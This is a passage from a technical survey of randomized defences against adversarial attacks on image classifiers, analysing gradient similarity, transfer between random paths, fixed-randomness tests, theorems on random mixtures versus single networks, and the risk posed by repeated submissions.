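In *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020) saw such diminishing returns on a network that, like Random Self-Ensemble, adds noise before every convolution layer. Averaging ten draws lowered accuracy by about 10% compared with plain PGD, and further draws gained less and less. They concluded that the noise was hiding useful gradients from the attack. Under the model, another explanation is that the attack had already found most of what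 the draws share, so it had little left to gain from averaging. We can't tell from a plateau in accuracy which explanation is right.

### What a low similarity is worth

A similarity of 0.32 sounds low, but it may be enough for an attack to succeed. Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, worked out the exact condition for classifiers that add up weighted inputs. If the attacker's direction has a similarity *c* to the best direction for the network that classifies the picture, the change must be 1/*c* times as large as the smallest change that would work:

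distance in the attacker's direction = shortest distance / c

At a similarity of 0.32 the attacker needs a change about three times as large, and at 0.1 a change ten times as large. If *c* is zero or negative, no change in that direction works. The table applies this rule to three paths of different strength, again with ρ = 0.1:

| Smallest change that fools the path, as a share of the limit | Attack made on one other path | Attack on the average of unlimited draws | Attack on the path itself |
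|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| 20% | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| 50% | fails | fails | succeeds |

In this model, averaging helps the attacker only on paths of moderate strength. A fragile path fails under almost any attack, so a new draw cannot protect it. A path that resists changes up to half the limit is safe from an attacker who does not know the draw, however long the attacker computes. Random paths should therefore help most when each path is already somewhat robust, for instance from adversarial training.

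A single change to the input can also fool several fragile paths at once, even when their gradients are dissimilar. Suppose the gradients of eight paths have no similarity to one another (ρ = 0). An attacker who adds up the eight gradients gets a direction with a similarity of 1/√8, or 0.35, to each. If each path fails after a change of a third of the limit along its own gradient, a change of the full limit in the combined direction fools all eight.

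Real networks are more complicated than weighted sums, but the rule seems to work for small changes. Däubener and Fischer tested it on a small random network with 100 pictures of clothes, and it matched the measured accuracy well for weak attacks. They also attacked larger networks that randomly switch off activations, using gradients averaged over 1, 5, 10 or 100 draws. With more draws, the attacker's direction moved closer to the best one and accuracy fell, but the similarity between the two directions always stayed below 1. Networks whose answers varied more between draws had lower similarities and higher accuracy under attack.

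Their theory also predicts that averaging the network's own answers over more draws should not change its robustness. Averaging brings the network's gradient closer to the attacker's direction, which helps the attacker, but it also makes the gradient shorter, so the same change to the input moves the scores less, and the two effects cancel. In a test on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was 47.18% with one draw per answer and 47.02% with a hundred. But in the purification tests by Du, Hill and Cai, 50 draws lowered accuracy under a strong attack by two to five points. Averaging may have changed so little in the CIFAR-10 test because those networks gave nearly the same scores on every draw. A more variable network trained on the pictures of clothes gained about three points from averaging, so the prediction is only approximate.

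### Transfer between the paths of one network

Dong and colleagues measured how well attacks transfer between the paths of RNA, whose 20 normalisation layers each have two versions. They grouped pairs of paths by the number of layers in which the two differed, and sampled ten pairs for each number. They then made adversarial examples on one path of each pair and classified them on the other. When ten layers differed, accuracy averaged 61.09%, compared with 52.16% for an ordinary network under direct attack.

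In use, two randomly drawn paths typically differ in ten layers, and they differ in 6 to 14 layers about 96% of the time. The result also agrees with the 60.69% that Dong and colleagues measured under PGD-20, where the attack and the final answer also use separately drawn paths.

The transferred attack lowered accuracy by 23 points, from 84.29% to 61.09%. If a direct attack on a single RNA path left 52% accuracy, as on the ordinary network, it would lower accuracy by 32 points, and about 70% of the damage would have carried over. This estimate is rough because RNA's paths have different layers and training from the ordinary network. The 70% figure is somewhat higher than the three fifths that Mądry and colleagues found between two separately trained networks, which makes sense because RNA's paths share all their convolution weights.

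The experiment also used the weakest attack in the model, a change computed on one other path. An attacker who averages over many paths should do better, so accuracy against a well-informed attacker is probably lower than 61.09%. The size of the difference depends on how similar the paths' gradients are. Dong and colleagues plotted gradient similarities for several types of normalisation and found them much higher for two types that use stored averages than for the pair that RNA uses.

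An older design shows how much the shared parts matter. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes a small network with three places where an autoencoder, a component that compresses a signal and rebuilds it with less noise, can be switched on or off. The designers made adversarial examples with all three autoencoders on and tried them on the other arrangements. Transfer was limited under three attacks, but it was greater to arrangements with two autoencoders on than to those with one. This surprised the designers, but the model predicts it, because an arrangement with two autoencoders on differs from the attacked one in only one place, not two.

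### A bound on transfer

Dong and colleagues derived an upper limit on transfer between two networks. The limit is a fraction whose numerator is the sum of the two networks' errors on ordinary data. The denominator is the networks' loss on the attacker's chosen class, minus one term for the steepness of the loss and another for how quickly its gradient changes. The limit is therefore low when the networks are accurate and their losses are smooth.

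Gradient similarity enters through the steepness term, which contains the factor:

√((1 + S)/2) + 1

Here *S* is the highest similarity between the two gradients. The factor is 2 when the gradients are identical and 1.71 when they are at right angles, a reduction of only 15% in this term. Halving the steepness of the loss halves the term. The bound supports the choice of smooth normalisation layers, but it is little help in estimating how far transfer falls when paths become less alike. In the simple model above, by contrast, transfer depends only on similarity.

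### Designs that make gradients dissimilar on purpose

Ma and colleagues set a lower bound on the randomness of CTRW to keep the similarity between draws low. In the terms of the model, the mean weights μ are the shared part and the noise σ·δ is the draw-specific part. To check the effect of the bound, they counted how often the weights from two draws had a similarity below a threshold close to zero:

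| Data and training | Samples below the threshold | Lowest similarity found | Accuracy under PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, lower bound on σ | 45.6% | −0.06 | 69.48% |
| CIFAR-10, no bound | 0% | 0.78 | 54.59% |
| CIFAR-100, lower bound on σ | 41.2% | −0.07 | 42.01% |
| CIFAR-100, no bound | 0% | 0.74 | 30.05% |

With the bound, the random weights from different draws often had almost nothing in common, and accuracy under attack was 12 to 15 points higher.

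The counts compare the random weights, not the input gradients, which also depend on all the later layers. Ma and colleagues argue that the later layers contribute almost the same gradient on every draw, so comparing the weights is a reasonable substitute for comparing the gradients. Even if they are right, low similarity protects CTRW less than it would a network with many separate paths, because an attacker can get the shared part without averaging by setting δ to zero.

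*DRIFT* takes the same idea further and penalises similar gradients during training. The defence places small, randomly chosen image filters in front of a trained classifier. Its training lowers the squared cosine between the gradients that reach the image through different filters. On ImageNet with a limit of 4/255, a ResNet protected by four such filters kept 53.78% accuracy under PGD with averaging, compared with 3.70% for filters trained without the penalties. Both versions scored about 76% against an attacker who knew the classifier but not the filters, so dissimilar gradients helped only when the attacker took the filters into account.

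This is the clearest evidence that lowering the similarity can make averaging less effective. But four filters are few enough for an attacker to target each one, so it does not yet show that the network is safe. Even if the filters' gradients were completely unrelated, their average would have a similarity of 0.5 to each, enough to fool any filter that fails at less than half the limit. An attack such as ARC, which counts fooled classifiers, would be a better test than one that averages the loss.

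The theory behind the penalty also has a gap. For a small change, the loss rises in proportion to the cosine, but under the theory the success of a transferred attack is at most proportional to the squared cosine. At a cosine of 0.3, the transferred change causes 30% of the largest possible rise, compared with 9% if the squared cosine is used.

### Fixing the randomness

In a fixed-randomness test, the attack and the final classification use the same draw. For a path network the procedure is simple:

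1. Draw a path and keep it.
2. Run PGD on that path alone.
3. Classify the altered picture on the same path.
4. Repeat with other paths and average the results.

No mismatch between draws can disturb this attack, and it needs no averaging. Liu and Wei used such a test to divide the robustness of a random defence into two parts in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*:

robust accuracy = accuracy with the same draw + what the mismatch of draws adds

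They call the first part "bona fide" robustness and the second the randomness residual. The equation holds by definition, since the residual is whatever is left after the first part. They use experiments to study how large each part is and what determines it.

They tested diffusion purification on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures at a limit of 8/255. Clean accuracy was about 86%. The results under attack were:

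| How the attacker computed the change | Accuracy | Added by the mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| On the same draw that classifies the picture | 23.7% | 0 |
| PGD with EOT, 15 draws per step | 59.3% | 35.6 points |
| PGD with uncontrolled randomness | 71.9% | 48.2 points |
| On one fixed draw, then classified on another | 77.4% | 53.7 points |

Under plain PGD, about two thirds of the measured robustness came from the mismatch between the path attacked and the path used for prediction. On ImageNet at 4/255, accuracy fell from 63.7% to 29.5% when Liu and Wei fixed the randomness. However, their attack approximated the gradient because computing it exactly was too slow.

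The last row of the table shows an explicit transferred attack, and accuracy under it is close to accuracy under ordinary PGD. Changes computed on two different draws had an average similarity of only 0.08. A change computed with EOT had a similarity of 0.17 to one computed on the final draw, which is why Liu and Wei regard EOT as a transferred attack too.

These similarities fit the simple model fairly well. With ρ = 0.08, the model predicts a similarity of 0.21 for 15 draws and a ceiling of 0.28. The match is loose because Liu and Wei compared finished changes after 40 steps, while the model describes single gradients. The model still suggests that 15 draws were too few, and Liu and Wei expect an attack with many more to lower accuracy further. Stronger attacks on similar purifiers have already lowered it further. Liu and Wei cite two groups that measured about 46% accuracy under attacks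 with EOT, and the attack by Du, Hill and Cai reduced accuracy to 40.20%.

### Why the mismatch matters so much in purification

Liu and Wei explain the residual with a geometric model similar to Däubener and Fischer's rule. For each image, the directions that fool a given draw form a cap around the best direction, so a change succeeds if it points close enough to that direction. They tested this on an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier by gradually turning random directions towards the best one while keeping the size of the change fixed. On a typical image, accuracy fell sharply, from 75% to 25% within about a ninth of the turn, as expected if the directions form a cap.

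Pictures differ in how wide their caps are. A picture that is easy to misclassify has a wide cap, so even a change with a similarity of 0.1 may fall inside it. A small rise in similarity, from 0.08 to 0.17, can therefore lower accuracy by 18 points, because the changes then fall inside the caps of many more pictures.

The residual is so large here because the noise added during purification affects the cleaned picture far more than the attacker's change does, about 170 times as much by Liu and Wei's measure. A path network may not behave this way. RNA's paths share their convolution weights, and in the rough estimate above, about 70% of the damage carried over from one path to another. For purification, the figure is 14%, since the attack from another draw lowered clean accuracy by 8 points and the attack on the same draw lowered it by 62.

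The robustness that remains with fixed randomness comes instead from how purification treats nearby pictures. For any one draw, it brings them closer together, which shrinks the attacker's change before it reaches the classifier. The version in the table reduced small random changes to 23% of their original size. With fixed randomness, a version that reduced them to 28% had 10.9% accuracy, and one that reduced them to 20% had 34.9%.

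### The same test on path networks

Diffusion purification puts a random preprocessor in front of one fixed classifier, so its percentages do not apply to path networks. The published accuracies of RNA and CTRW under PGD combine the two parts of the equation, and comparing them with an ordinary network's accuracy does not separate those parts.

Cai and colleagues came close to a fixed-randomness test on a path network when they directly attacked the path extracted from Ensemble-in-One. Its accuracy fell to 3.4% at a perturbation limit of 0.03. But they had trained that path further after extraction, and they did not report the whole random network's accuracy under the same attack. RNA starts from adversarial training, so its individual paths should do much better. If those paths matched the ordinary network at about 52%, the mismatch between paths would add about nine points to RNA's accuracy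 under PGD, a much smaller share than in purification.

### Is the added part real?

Liu and Wei describe the residual as gradient masking, and there are good reasons to discount the residual. Adversarial examples still exist, because for each draw some attack fools the classifier on most pictures. Anyone who learns the draw, for example because the software reuses a known random seed, can use that attack. The size of the residual also depends on the tester's skill: it was 48 points under plain PGD and 36 under EOT, and a more patient attacker would reduce it again. An owner who switched to a fixed path would lose the residual once the attacker found out which path it was.

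On the other hand, a fixed-randomness test may be too pessimistic for a network that keeps its draws secret. The attacker in such a test knows the outcome of the draw, which even Athalye and colleagues do not allow a white-box attacker to know. The test therefore measures robustness against a stronger attacker than the usual white-box one. In the simple model, the ceiling of √ρ applies to every attacker who does not know the draw, however much computation they have.

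In the earlier example of two paths, one change fools only path A and another fools only path B. A fixed-randomness test reports 0% accuracy, but an attacker who does not know the draw succeeds only half the time. If no single change fools both paths, the 50-point difference is real protection for that query. If such a change exists but the attack used in the test failed to find it, the difference comes from the attack's failure rather than from the defence. The equation cannot distinguish these cases because the test gives the same figures in both.

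The two kinds of test are therefore most useful together. An attack made without knowing the draw, such as EOT, gives an accuracy figure that a better attack could lower, and a fixed-randomness test shows roughly how far it could fall if the attacker knew everything. For the purifier in the table, accuracy against a single attempt by a well-informed attacker is probably between 23.7% and 59.3%, and results from stronger attacks on similar purifiers suggest the lower half of that range. Whether accuracy stays in the upper part of the range depends on whether the draw stays secret and how many attempts the attacker gets.

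### Attacks made on outside networks

An attacker can also ignore the paths and compute the adversarial change on a separate network. The random choice of path adds no noise to this attack's gradients, so the attack is a useful check on a white-box result. Its strength depends heavily on which separate network the attacker uses. Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, attacked four ordinary ImageNet classifiers with changes of up to 16/255. Changes computed on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 succeeded 76.0% of the time on average, compared with 44.0% for changes computed on an ordinary ResNet-50.

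On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the order was reversed. Against ordinary targets, attacks from an ordinary source succeeded 83.9% of the time, while attacks from two adversarially trained sources succeeded 29.1% and 24.9% of the time. But when the target was adversarially trained, Mądry and colleagues found that examples from an ordinary copy had almost no effect. Anyone testing a random-path network should therefore try several outside sources, including one trained in the same way as the target.

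Many attacks of this kind randomly resize the picture at every step to try to find a change that works more widely. In the ImageNet test, this raised the success rate of the ordinary source to 58.6% but lowered that of the adversarially trained source to 65.7%. Jiang and Chen suggest that this may be because resizing distorts every network's gradient but removes noise only from gradients that are noisy. This agrees with the simple model, in which averaging gains little when the gradients are already alike. A tester who leaves resizing on may underestimate the best outside attack and so overestimate the defence.

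### Attacks that carry over between different defences

Dziedzic and Krishnan asked whether an attacker even needs to know which random defence a network uses. They protected one CIFAR-10 classifier in several ways, some random and some not, and tried attacks made against each defence on all the others. The attacker adjusted the change to the assumed defence only once. The table gives the accuracy that remained under four of the defences, where the undefended classifier's clean accuracy was 93.56%:

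| Attack made against | Frequency compression | Fewer colour levels | Gaussian noise | Laplace noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency compression | 0.20% | 80.75% | 81.15% | 78.70% |
| Fewer colour levels | 3.85% | 0.70% | 47.30% | 62.35% |
| Gaussian noise | 4.45% | 48.70% | 51.50% | 60.15% |
| Laplace noise | 3.05% | 23.35% | 23.80% | 46.70% |

Attacks made against Laplace noise, which has more extreme values than Gaussian noise, carried over best. They did more damage to the network with Gaussian noise than attacks made against Gaussian noise did. Attacks made against frequency compression hardly carried over. With unlimited adjustments, the attack made against Laplace noise reduced accuracy to zero.

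Part of this transfer comes from the size of the changes. An altered picture must lie well beyond the boundary between classes to stay misclassified under strong noise, and it then stays misclassified under weaker disturbances too. Under Däubener and Fischer's rule, a larger change makes up for a poorer direction, but an attacker who must stay within 8/255 can enlarge the change much less. The defences also all passed the disturbed picture to the same classifier, so the attacks had more in common to exploit than they would have on paths with different weights.

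## Whether a random mixture can beat the best single network

Without random draws, a network's owner would deploy the best path available, so random draws are worthwhile only if the random network outperforms that path. Several groups have proved results on this question that seem to conflict, mainly because they compare the random network with different alternatives.

### The risk of a random mixture

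A random mixture holds several classifiers, its members, and uses each with a set probability. A random-path network is a mixture whose members are its paths. The adversarial risk of a mixture is the chance that it gets an input wrong when the attacker makes the best possible change within the limit. It equals one minus the robust accuracy that a perfect attack would measure. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, write it as:

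η(α) = E[ max over δ of Σᵢ αᵢ · 1{fᵢ(x + δ) ≠ y} ]

Here fᵢ is a member, αᵢ is the probability of drawing it, and 1{…} is 1 if that member answers wrongly and 0 otherwise. The attacker knows the probabilities but must pick one change δ before the network draws a member. For each input, the attacker therefore wants the δ that maximizes the total probability of the members that answer wrongly.

An attacker who saw the draw first could make a separate change for each member, and the risk would be the average of the members' own risks. Having to use one change for all of them can only hold the attacker back, so the mixture's risk is at most that average. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, worked out the exact difference:

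risk of the mixture = average risk of the members − average matching penny gap

The matching penny gap is named after a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. For a single input, the gap is the total probability of the members of the mixture that the attacker can fool one at a time, minus the largest total probability of members that the attacker can fool with a single change to the input. If the attacker can fool six of eight equally likely paths separately, but no more than four with the same change, the gap is 6/8 − 4/8 = 2/8.

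A mixture can have a lower risk than the average of its members and still do worse than the best one. It beats the best member exactly when the gap between the average risk and the mixture's risk is larger than the distance between the average risk and the lowest one. For example, if two equally likely members have risks of 40% and 60%, the average is 50%, so the gap must exceed 10 percentage points.

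The gap between the members' average risk under attack and the mixture's risk can be anything from zero to the whole average. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues describe an input surrounded by the straight boundaries of infinitely many members, each just within the attacker's reach in a different direction. The attacker can fool any one member, but no single change fools two, so a mixture spread evenly over all of them has a risk of zero. If the members' boundaries instead run parallel, one behind another, a change that crosses the furthest boundary within reach also crosses all the nearer ones. The gap is then zero, and the best member is at least as good as any mixture.

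On unaltered inputs, a mixture's error is the average of its members' errors, so reducing that error never requires randomness, as *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) shows.

### Two classifiers, each used half the time

With two classifiers, every input falls into one of five groups. The table gives each group an invented share and shows the chance of a wrong answer:

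| What the attacker can do | Share of inputs | First alone | Second alone | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fool only the first | b = 0.20 | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Fool only the second | c = 0.25 | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Fool either, but never both with one change | d = 0.10 | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| Fool both with one change | e = 0.15 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fool neither | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Risk | | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.425 |

The first classifier has a risk of b + d + e, and the mixture has a risk of (b + c + d)/2 + e. The mixture is therefore better exactly when:

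c − b < d

In the table, 0.05 is less than 0.10, so the mixture has a lower risk than either classifier alone. If d were 0.04 and e were 0.21 instead, both classifiers would keep the same risks, but the mixture's would rise to 0.455, and the owner should use the first classifier every time.

Dbouk and Shanbhag proved this condition for any two classifiers and also showed that no other probabilities are worth trying. If the network uses the first classifier with probability α, the risk is:

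αb + (1 − α)c + max(α, 1 − α)·d + e

As α goes from 0 to 1, the risk follows one straight line up to α = 0.5 and another after it, so it is lowest in the middle or at one of the ends. The owner therefore does best by either tossing a fair coin or always using the better classifier. In the example, the risk is 0.50 at α = 0, 0.4625 at 0.25, 0.425 at 0.5, 0.4375 at 0.75 and 0.45 at 1, so the fair coin is best.

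### "Randomization matters"

An earlier theorem appears to promise much more. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, proved that for any deterministic classifier there is a random mixture with a lower risk. Their setting has two classes and an attacker who does not randomise. The attacker also pays a penalty λ, between 0 and 1, for every input they change, where causing an error is worth 1. (They proved a similar result for a penalty on the size of the change.)

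The proof starts from any classifier h₁. The attacker makes the best attack on h₁, and the defender finds the classifier h₂ that does best against that attack. A mixture that uses h₁ with probability α, and h₂ otherwise, then has a lower risk than h₁ alone, after subtracting the attacker's penalties, whenever:

max(λ, 1 − λ) < α < 1

This result depends largely on the penalty. Suppose λ is 0.3 and α is 0.8. A change that fools only h₂ works 20% of the time but carries a penalty of 0.3, so the attacker will not make it. A change that fools only h₁ is still worth making, but it gives the attacker 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, compared with 0.7 against h₁ alone. The defender therefore gains without making any new attack worthwhile. As the penalty shrinks, the allowed range for α shrinks too, and with no penalty it is empty. The usual tests let the attacker change every input up to the limit without penalty,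 so the theorem does not apply to them.

Pinot and colleagues used this idea to build a practical method called boosted adversarial training. They reported 55% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. Dbouk and Shanbhag later used ARC to attack the random pairs that this method produces, and found them less robust than the first network alone.

The two-classifier calculation gives a tighter limit for the ResNet-20 pair than the earlier estimate of 51%, which assumed that the second network was always right. Dbouk and Shanbhag assume instead that an attacker can fool the second network on every input. The pair is then right at most 90% of the time on the 45.66% of inputs where the first network resists attack, and at most 10% of the time on the other 54.34%, so its overall accuracy is at most 46.5%.

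Choosing between these two networks with a fair coin would probably not have beaten using the first alone. For that, d would have to exceed 45.66% of all inputs, because the second network's risk is 45.66 points higher than the first's. The attacker can fool the first network on only 54.34% of inputs, so about five in six of those would have to be inputs where no single change fools both networks.

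### How much more classifiers can add

For larger mixtures, Dbouk and Shanbhag derived limits that depend only on the members' own risks. With the risks in order from lowest to highest, η₁ to η_M, every mixture satisfies:

min over k of (ηₖ / k) ≤ risk of the mixture ≤ η_M

The upper limit means that a mixture is never worse than its worst member. Combining the members' answers into one can give a worse result than any member alone. For example, suppose a single change to each of three inputs fools paths A and B on the first, A and C on the second, and B and C on the third. Each path fails on two of the three inputs, as does a random draw on average, but a majority vote fails on all three. Dbouk and Shanbhag make the same point about networks that average their members' scores.

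At the lower limit, two classifiers with risks of 0.45 and 0.50 would have a combined risk of 0.25. Adding a second classifier with more than twice the first's risk can never help. Reaching the limit requires classifiers that an attacker almost never fools with the same input, which is difficult because attacks transfer between classifiers.

Their own method, BARRE, tries to get closer by training each new network on attacks against the whole mixture so far, including the new network. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under ARC. The mixtures hold four networks for ResNet-18 and five for the others:

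| Architecture | One adversarially trained network | Mixture of independently trained networks | BARRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 41.99% | 45.77% | 47.35% |
| MobileNetV1 | 46.22% | 49.57% | 49.91% |
| ResNet-18 | 48.72% | 51.43% | 52.13% |

These gains of 3.4 to 5.4 points are better evidence for random mixtures than most earlier results, because the attack counts how many networks it fools and the mixture is compared with a single network under the same attack. Clean accuracy also rose, from 80.96% to 83.54% for ResNet-18. Most of the improvement came from mixing independently trained networks, without any special effort to make them differ.

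The gains are also far below the theoretical limit. If all four ResNet-18s were as robust as the first, the formula would allow a robust accuracy of about 87%, but the mixture stayed near 52%. The version with two networks had a robust accuracy of 50.51%, so d was about 3.6% of inputs if both networks were equally robust, and more if the second was weaker. The attacker could fool the first network on 51% of inputs, so one change probably fooled both networks on most of the inputs where both were vulnerable, which may explain why four networks gained so little.

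### A deterministic classifier that does at least as well

These comparisons all compare a mixture with its own members. An owner could also combine the members into a new deterministic classifier. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved that when there are two classes, some such combination is always at least as robust as the mixture.

Suppose the classes are "cat" and "dog", and let h(x) be the probability that the mixture classifies picture x as "cat". This is equivalent to drawing a number t at random between 0 and 1 and outputting "cat" whenever h(x) is above t. Each value of t gives a deterministic classifier. If the picture shows a cat, the attacker wants to make h(x) as low as possible, and the change that does this is the best attack for every value of t. The attacker therefore does just as well without knowing t. The mixture's risk is at least the average risk of these threshold classifiers,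 and exactly the average if the mixture has finitely many members, so at least one of them has a risk no higher than the mixture's.

With two classifiers used half the time each, there are only two such rules. One answers "cat" if either classifier does, and the other only if both do. On a picture of a cat, the "either" rule fails only when one change fools both classifiers (0.15 of inputs in the earlier example). On a picture of a dog, it fails whenever the attacker can fool at least one classifier (0.70 of inputs). If half the pictures are cats and these shares are the same for both classes, the "either" rule's risk is (0.15 + 0.70)/2 = 0.425, the same as the mixture's. If the shares differ between cats and dogs, one of the two rules may beat the mixture.

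With eight equally likely paths, each rule labels the picture "cat" if at least k paths classify it as a cat, where k ranges from one to eight. The best rule is not necessarily a simple majority. When the randomness is noise added to the picture, the matching deterministic classifier is a form of randomized smoothing with an adjustable threshold.

This is consistent with the result about beating the best member. In the example, the mixture's risk of 0.425 is lower than that of either classifier. The "either" rule matches it, but that rule is a third classifier that has to run the other two for every answer. The random draw gets the same risk with half the computation. The results for BARRE are similar with ten classes, where the theorem does not strictly apply. An ensemble that averaged the scores of four ResNet-18s reached 52.15%, almost the same as BARRE's 52.13%, but used four times the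 computation per answer.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also show that the best single classifier is as robust as the best mixture if the owner can choose freely from a set of two-class classifiers that contains the "either" and "both" rules for any two of its members. The set of all possible classifiers meets this condition, but the set of networks of one fixed size probably does not, because a single ResNet-18 may be unable to reproduce the "either" rule for two others.

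Pinot and colleagues' theorem also compares mixtures with deterministic classifiers in general, but it assumes that the attacker is penalized for each change. If changes within the limit carry no penalty, no random classifier for two classes can beat every deterministic one.

### More than two classes

The threshold argument fails with three classes, because a rule such as "answer any class with a probability above t" may accept two classes or none. In some three-class cases, the best classifier has to be random. *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification* (2022) gives an example with three equally likely pictures, each of a different class. The attacker can alter any two into the same picture, but not all three.

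A deterministic classifier can protect only one of these three pictures. If it always answers correctly near the first, it misclassifies the second and third wherever their reach overlaps that of the first, so its risk is at least 2/3. A random classifier can choose between the two possible classes with equal probability in each overlap, which gives every picture a risk of 1/2.

Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, call the difference between the lowest possible risks of deterministic and random classifiers the randomization gap. The gap is 1/6 in the example with three pictures and always zero for two classes. The paper gives data for which it comes arbitrarily close to 1/2. With ten pictures of ten classes, arranged like the three, the best deterministic classifier has a risk of 90% and the best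 random one 50%.

Those arrangements are impossible under the per-pixel limit that most tests use. Under that limit, each pixel value has its own permitted range around the original. If the ranges of three pictures overlap in pairs at every pixel, all three share a permitted value at every pixel, so the attacker can alter them into the same picture and randomness doesn't help. Randomness can still help in other arrangements, such as a ring of five pictures of different classes in which each picture's ranges overlap only with those of its two neighbours. A deterministic classifier can protect only two of the five, so its risk is 3/5, while a random one again reaches 1/2.

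Gnecco Heredia and colleagues identified which patterns of overlap a gap requires, but such a pattern does not guarantee a gap, and checking whether the gap reaches a given size is computationally hard in general. The best random classifier can also be very sensitive to the data. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) describes a case in which a robust classifier must give each of three classes a probability of 1/3 at one point. Moving the third class even slightly out of reach changes its probability there to zero and lowers the best possible risk from 2/3 to 1/3.

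These proofs may not apply much to photographs. They require that an attacker can alter pictures of different classes into the same picture. The usual limits on attacks assume that a permitted change never alters what a picture shows. If so, a perfect deterministic classifier would have no risk, and randomness could not improve on it. Any gain from random draws on CIFAR-10 would then come from the flaws of real networks, so the mixture should be compared with other networks an owner could train and run.

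### Paths that share weights

Dbouk and Shanbhag make no assumptions about the classifiers in a mixture, so their results hold for paths with shared layers. Paths trained together tend to be about equally robust, as those extracted from Ensemble-in-One were under transferred attacks. This keeps c − b small, which makes one part of the two-classifier condition easier to meet. But shared layers also give the paths similar weaknesses, so a single change to an input is more likely to fool both. That moves inputs from d to e and makes the other part of the condition harder to meet. Drawing between such paths at random is therefore unlikely to help or harm much.

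Mixing very different networks has the opposite problem, because one can be much less accurate than the other. In tests by Dong and colleagues, a ResNet-18 with instance normalisation was 9.4 points less accurate under PGD-20 than one with batch normalisation. If that difference were exact, a coin toss between the two complete networks would beat the better one only if d were more than 9.4% of inputs. RNA partly avoids this problem by training both types of normalisation together in one network.

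The limit for large mixtures is almost useless for such a network, because dividing a risk of about a half by a million paths gives a number close to zero, which no real network will approach. The matching penny gap is more useful because a tester can estimate it. With perfect attacks, the estimate would equal the amount that Liu and Wei attribute to the mismatch of draws, but a weak attack on the mixture makes the estimate too large.

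To show that random draws help, a designer would also need to know the risk of the best path, which the published tests of HRS, RNA and CTRW do not report. If some paths are much weaker than others, equal probabilities may not be the best choice. For three classifiers, Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that the best probabilities are always among ten candidates, which include using one classifier half the time and the other two a quarter each. For larger mixtures, they adjust the probabilities step by step, attacking the current mixture each time. In one mixture of five MobileNetV1 networks, this procedure gave the last network a probability of zero. A designer could likewise remove weak paths from the draw. With a million paths, nobody could test every one, so the designer would have to drop particular layer versions instead.

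## How many attempts the attacker gets, and whether the draw stays secret

The comparisons between random mixtures and single networks assume that the attacker submits each altered picture once. Robust accuracy measured on one draw covers only that case. If the attacker can resubmit the picture, the network makes a new draw and the attacker gets another chance.

### The odds over repeated attempts

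Suppose an altered picture fools the network on a share *s* of its draws. If the draws are independent, the chance of at least one success in *N* submissions is:

1 − (1 − s)ᴺ

| Share of draws fooled | 1 submission | 10 submissions | 22 submissions | 100 submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 20% | 63% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

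An attacker can resend the same picture until a random path gives a wrong answer, but this doesn't work against a fixed path, which gives the same answer every time. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* calls this weakness of random defences the nag factor. In its test of randomized smoothing on CIFAR-10, the attacker kept resubmitting unaltered pictures and waited for a mistake. Over repeated submissions, the randomized model's accuracy fell below that of a version that used the same noise every time, even when each answer was a vote over 100 noisy copies. But this attacker did not try to exploit the fixed noise, as someone who had worked out an owner's fixed path would.

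A majority vote removes most of the risk from pictures that fool few draws. If a picture fools 10% of draws, a vote over 11 draws is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the chance that at least one of ten submissions succeeds is about 0.3%. If it fools 60% of draws, the vote is usually wrong the first time, and the attacker will almost certainly succeed by the second or third attempt.

### Why an average over pictures is not enough

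The formula uses the success rate for a single picture, but most papers report only an average over all pictures. Two networks can both have a robust accuracy of 90% on a single draw. In the first, every altered picture fools 10% of draws. In the second, 10% of the pictures fool every draw and the rest fool none. After ten submissions of each picture, the first network has classified 35% of the pictures correctly every time, and the second has done so for 90%.

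RNA's 60.69% accuracy under PGD-20 is an average of this kind. If the attacker submits each picture ten times, the share classified correctly every time could be anywhere from 0.7%, if all pictures are equally likely to be misclassified, to 60.69%, if each picture always gets the same result.

A tester should therefore classify each altered picture on many draws and report how often it succeeds. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* did this for sets of 100 altered pictures, running each picture 200 times. Many pictures succeeded on only some of the runs, whereas without randomness every picture either always succeeded or always failed.

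Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) proved in *DiffHammer* that such a test needs at least *M* draws per picture to give an unbiased estimate of the risk over *M* submissions. Fewer draws tend to make the network look more robust than it is. With one draw, for example, a picture that the network gets right 90% of the time will usually count as safe. With 100 draws, a tester can estimate the risk for any number of submissions up to 100.

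### Tests that count repeated submissions

The most detailed tests of this kind concern diffusion purification, the random cleaning of pictures before classification. Wang, Fu and colleagues tested it on 512 CIFAR-10 pictures at a limit of 8/255. After each step of the attack, they classified the altered picture on ten draws. They reported the average accuracy and the share of pictures that the classifier got right on all ten. The same ten draws supplied the gradients for the next step, so the repeated test added almost no computation.

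When averaging gradients, their attack gives more weight to the draws it estimates a single change could fool together, because the others may pull the change in a different direction.

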